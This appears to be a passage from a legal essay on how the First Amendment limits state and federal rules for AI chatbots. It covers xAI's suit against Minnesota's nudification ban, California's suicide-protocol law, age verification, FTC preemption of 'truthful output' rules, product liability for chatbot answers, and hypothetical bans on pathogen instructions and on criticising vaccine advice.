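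The state also argued that xAI could not represent its users, because the company bans nudification and has sued people who got around its controls. That argument is persuasive for users who undress strangers in images, but less so for those who make such images with consent, since xAI has an ordinary business reason to allow them to.

In a statement filed on 18 August, the US Justice Department took no position on the injunction but argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

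### What the courts decided, and on what grounds

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. In both rulings he relied heavily on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which he wrote "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, noting that xAI did not dispute Minnesota's interest in curbing these images.

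According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The September ruling against xAI therefore gives no guidance on whether a state may ban nudification tools.

Frank had recent authority for considering delay. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block another Minnesota law, on political deepfakes, because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). xAI's three-month delay was much shorter. Techdirt objects that a continuing loss of speech rights does not become harmless because a company sues late, and a Supreme Court plurality wrote in 1976 that losing those rights even briefly is an irreparable injury. The state argued that xAI's costs would be small because it could adjust its tool. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification'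 Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. But if the change also stopped people from making lawful pictures, it is part of the injury.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Judges normally consider the likely outcome before granting such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it does not decide any First Amendment question.

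### Whether a rule governs the product or the words

Minnesota's main legal argument was that HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. The state cited a 2026 Third Circuit decision that computer code for making 3D-printed guns was not expressive. It also relied on a 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling on a federal ban on tools that break digital locks. That court said using such tools has no more to do with reading than using a lock pick to break into a bookshop.

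The comparison fails because a gun file produces a gun, while Grok Imagine produces a picture, and HF 1606 identifies the forbidden feature by what the picture shows. An official would have to look at the picture to know whether the company had broken the law, much as Gilbert's officials had to read a sign.

Lyons makes a similar criticism of the design claims in *Garcia*. He argues that the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, so calling the problem a design defect cannot avoid strict scrutiny. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral from a suit for inflicting emotional distress. The legal claim was neutral on its face, but the family's distress came from the message on the signs.

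Under *Chiles*, a state cannot win just by calling a speech rule a conduct rule, but some rules do concern how a company builds and checks its product. NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* therefore goes too far in arguing that *Chiles* ended attempts to treat rules against certain AI recommendations as regulation of "business conduct".

Three duties aimed at the same danger show the difference. Suppose a state worries that chatbots encourage users to harm themselves.

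A state could require each developer to run a set of simulated conversations before release and keep the results. An inspector could check compliance without reading real users' chats, and the developer could still release the chatbot unchanged. This is close to ordinary product testing. The requirement would be legally riskier if the state also demanded the developer's opinion on which content is harmful and a plan to suppress it, the combination that failed in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

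A law requiring a company to have a protocol comes closer to regulating what its chatbot says. The state sets the subject and the aim, but the company chooses how the chatbot responds. Much of the free speech question depends on whether the state judges the company by the quality of its procedure or by each sentence the procedure fails to stop.

If the state instead requires chatbots to refuse any conversation about suicide, it directly restricts speech based on its subject, even though engineers would carry out the order by changing a filter. The rule would deny answers to a nurse checking warning signs and a father trying to understand his son's death, as well as to users in danger.

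Rules such as limits on session length are closer to true design rules, because a two-hour limit applies whatever the chat is about. They can still burden speech, but a state has a good argument that intermediate scrutiny applies.

### Suicide protocols

California's SB 243 prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, when they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report to the state each year how many referrals it made, without identifying users.

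The referral is compelled speech, and *Zauderer* review fits it imperfectly because the hotline is someone else's service, like those in the *NIFLA* notice. But no operator's purpose is to oppose suicide hotlines, and the notice appears only when a user's own words make it relevant. The requirement would have a good chance even under strict scrutiny, because California could not easily reach the same person at the same moment with its own advertisement. Colorado made a similar argument about its social media notice and lost for lack of evidence, so California should present research showing that a referral during a conversation helps.

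The duty to prevent "content" is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. If a court read it to cover every mention of suicide, an operator would need a protocol to keep its system from describing the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. A judge could avoid that result by reading the law to cover only replies that encourage or assist self-harm in a user at risk. The law lets the operator design the protocol, which supports this narrower reading.

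In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned "advising" and "encouraging" suicide, because they covered too much general discussion. The defendant, William Melchert-Dinkel, was a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court upheld the ban on assisting a suicide, which can include giving a particular person instructions. The decision suggests that a ban on chatbots giving at-risk users a method is much safer legally than a ban on any reply that might seem to approve of suicide. The ruling protects even encouragement aimed at one vulnerable person, though another court might well uphold a ban limited to that.

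### Limits for minors

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that because a state may keep such material from children, it may use ordinary means to check users' ages. The same reasoning should allow an age check on a chatbot that mostly produces pornography. It also supports another part of SB 243, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for users the operators know are minors.

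Most chatbots don't mainly produce sexual material, but Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, reads *Paxton* broadly enough to support requiring accounts and age checks for all of them. Thayer wrote the paper for a think tank that wants child safety rules. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool that an owner must fence because it attracts children, and cites the Court's examples of age checks for alcohol and tattoos.

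Those examples help less than Thayer suggests, because refusing a child alcohol or a tattoo doesn't deprive the child of information. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Court said that states have no free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed. A 15-year-old has a right to ask a chatbot about photosynthesis. An adult asking about her lease has a stronger objection to showing identification than the *Paxton* majority thought a visitor to a pornographic site had. But Thayer is probably right that a rule for all chatbots would be content-neutral and face intermediate scrutiny. He also advises legislators to avoid content-based limits.

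As Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, the GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it solicits minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourages suicide.

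The crime of soliciting minors looks easiest to defend, because it resembles conduct that is already illegal and requires a guilty state of mind. The crime of encouraging suicide would face the objection that succeeded in Melchert-Dinkel's case. The ban on companions for minors is the most doubtful, because the bill defines a companion partly by whether it simulates friendship or emotional interaction, and friendly conversation is not obscene for a 16-year-old. Congress would need evidence that companions harm teenagers generally and that parental controls or limits on use would not be enough.

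### Accuracy, neutrality and "truthful outputs"

A general duty on chatbots to tell the truth would be harder to defend than a narrower one. Falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection, as the Supreme Court made clear in United States v. Alvarez (2012), which concerned false claims about military medals. An official enforcing a general duty would also have to decide what is true about history, diet and economics. A state could instead require reasonable care in repeating the maximum dose printed on a packet of ibuprofen. That rule would still be content-based, but it would cover a fact that can be checked and that can injure someone if misstated.

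A law requiring political neutrality is even harder to defend. The *Moody* majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Lyons expects courts to strike down laws that impose viewpoint neutrality on chatbots. Under such a law, an official has to choose which views deserve equal treatment and what counts as the middle, even though the law sounds even-handed.

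The federal government has its own objection to state output rules. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The theory is that a state law requiring developers to skew truthful answers makes them deceive their users, and so conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices.

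The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency would pursue companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. Spencer Fane (2026) says that honest errors would not violate Section 5 and that blocking illegal content would not be a problem. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example. It said the law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideology and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal rules.

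This claim concerns federal power over states, not free speech, and it has weaknesses. Deception usually depends on what users do not know, so a developer might obey both laws by disclosing how it adjusts its answers. An agency's statement also cannot change the statute. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, told the FTC that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. TechFreedom (2026) found no FTC case about AI that had reached a decision on the merits, so the agency has no settled law to summarise.

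In court, the government has relied on a different argument. xAI sued over Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department's complaint alleged that the law violates equal protection by requiring discrimination (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). In a social media post, though, the White House adviser David Sacks described the issue as one of altering "truthful output" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado has since revised the law. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of burdensome state AI laws by 11 March, but had not done so when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared.

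The FTC's plan could also raise a First Amendment problem. The ACLU (2026) reminded the agency that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity. The FTC can treat it as ordinary false advertising if a company advertises its chatbot as neutral but secretly programs it to favour one party. But if the company made no such promise and the FTC punishes it because officials think its answers are ideological, the agency is enforcing a neutrality duty that a state could not impose.

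### Liability after harm

A state can let injured people sue instead of dictating what a chatbot says. The developer then chooses what the chatbot may say and pays for some of the harm that results. The most frequently cited cases involve a mushroom guide and maps for pilots.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that the threat of liability would stop people from sharing ideas.

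The plaintiffs pointed to cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products. In one, a chart showed two views of an airport approach at very different scales but made them look alike, and an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. In another, the chart accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure for landing in Alaska, and the company that sold it was still liable. The *Winter* court compared such charts to a compass, as highly technical tools, and said the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use one. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

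A chatbot's answer can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart. If a user asks which features distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, the answer is much like an encyclopedia page. If she uploads a photograph of the mushroom in her hand and the chatbot replies that it is safe to eat, she is using the chatbot as a tool, as a pilot uses a chart. The same is true when a chatbot calculates a child's dose of ibuprofen from his weight. People rely on such answers without weighing them as ideas, which strengthens the case for liability.

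*Winter* also protects an AI developer less than it protected Putnam. The court excused a publisher from checking an author's work, but a chatbot's answer has no separate author, and the developer trained the system that wrote it. A court could accept that the answer is speech and still ask whether the developer took reasonable care. Under *Snyder*, a jury still may not award damages because it dislikes an opinion. Cases about a wrong dose or a poisonous mushroom are easier because the jury would be judging a fact and a physical injury, with the kind of proof that reassured the Court about malpractice suits in *Chiles*.

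But this approach works only after someone has been hurt. If an AI system tells a patient to take the wrong dose, damages can compensate the patient and push the developer to improve, though they are little use against a disaster that could kill thousands.

### An imagined ban on pathogen instructions

Suppose a state bars developers from offering a chatbot that gives detailed instructions for making any pathogen on a published list. A court would first ask whether the instructions are speech. They probably are, because a person reads and learns from them. The state could cite the 3D-printed gun case, but that case would fit better if the chatbot sent commands directly to laboratory equipment.

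No exception covers the whole ban. The instructions do not incite anyone, and *Rice* requires a purpose that most developers lack. The ban is content-based, since an official must read an answer to see whether it contains the forbidden steps. But it is not viewpoint-based, because the chatbot could still argue for or against research on dangerous viruses, explain how they spread and criticise the list.

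The answers are not advertisements, so the commercial speech test does not apply. A licensing tradition does not clearly cover a manual that anyone can request, either. The state could argue that the burden on speech is incidental to its control of dangerous materials. This argument is stronger than Colorado's was in *Chiles*, because possessing many of these agents without registration is already a federal crime. But most people who ask will never make anything, so a careful legislature would prepare for strict scrutiny.

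The government's interest in preventing an epidemic is as compelling as any. *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that the Supreme Court will accept limits on teaching when the danger is grave, but the Court deferred to federal officials in that case and would defer less to a state. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the ruling is weak authority. The case also suggests that bans on facts already in print may fail.

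The dispute would therefore be about narrow tailoring. A developer would say that the state could instead control laboratory supplies and the sale of synthetic DNA, and that university libraries contain the same facts. The state could reply that those controls are incomplete, and that a chatbot, unlike a library, can detect a beginner's mistake and explain how to fix it. To support the second point, the state would need experiments comparing novices who have a capable chatbot with novices who do not.

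The law should cover only steps that materially help, let verified researchers use an unrestricted version, and require reasonable safeguards instead of punishing every answer that a determined user extracts. A statute without that last limit would repeat one of HF 1606's problems. Such a ban, with all three limits, would probably survive. A facial challenge would be especially difficult because most of what the law stops is plainly dangerous, and a judge asked for an injunction would weigh the answers a developer had to block against a possible epidemic. A vaccine scientist whom the chatbot wrongly refused would have a better chance with an as-applied challenge.

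### An imagined ban on questioning vaccine advice

A second state forbids chatbots from giving any answer that questions its health department's advice on vaccines. These answers are speech for the same reason, and they clearly fall outside the exceptions to free speech protection. Some would be false, but the fraud exception doesn't cover sincere mistakes.

The rule is viewpoint-based as well as content-based, because it would let a chatbot tell a parent that the official schedule is right but not that it is wrong. The Court found the same defect in Colorado's counselling law, and Justice Kagan's more lenient approach to neutral medical rules would not help this rule.

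The state could call the answers medical advice, but after *Chiles* that label would not lower the level of scrutiny. The state could not rely on the test for commercial speech either, because an answer about measles does not propose a sale. The ban would face at least strict scrutiny.

Preventing disease is a compelling interest, but the rule is badly fitted to it. It would forbid true and false criticism of official advice alike, and that advice changes. In 2025 federal health officials stopped recommending routine Covid-19 vaccination for healthy children, while the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend it for those under two. If the state followed the federal advice, a chatbot that accurately reported the academy's view would break the law. The next governor could reverse the advice, and the same statute would then forbid criticism of the opposite position.

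A court would almost certainly block this ban, and a developer could challenge it on its face because nearly every application is invalid. Narrowing the statute to false statements would help only a little, since the state would still punish errors on one side of a debate and ignore those on the other. The state could instead persuade parents by publishing its evidence, advertising, and putting its advice in a form that chatbots can easily find and quote.
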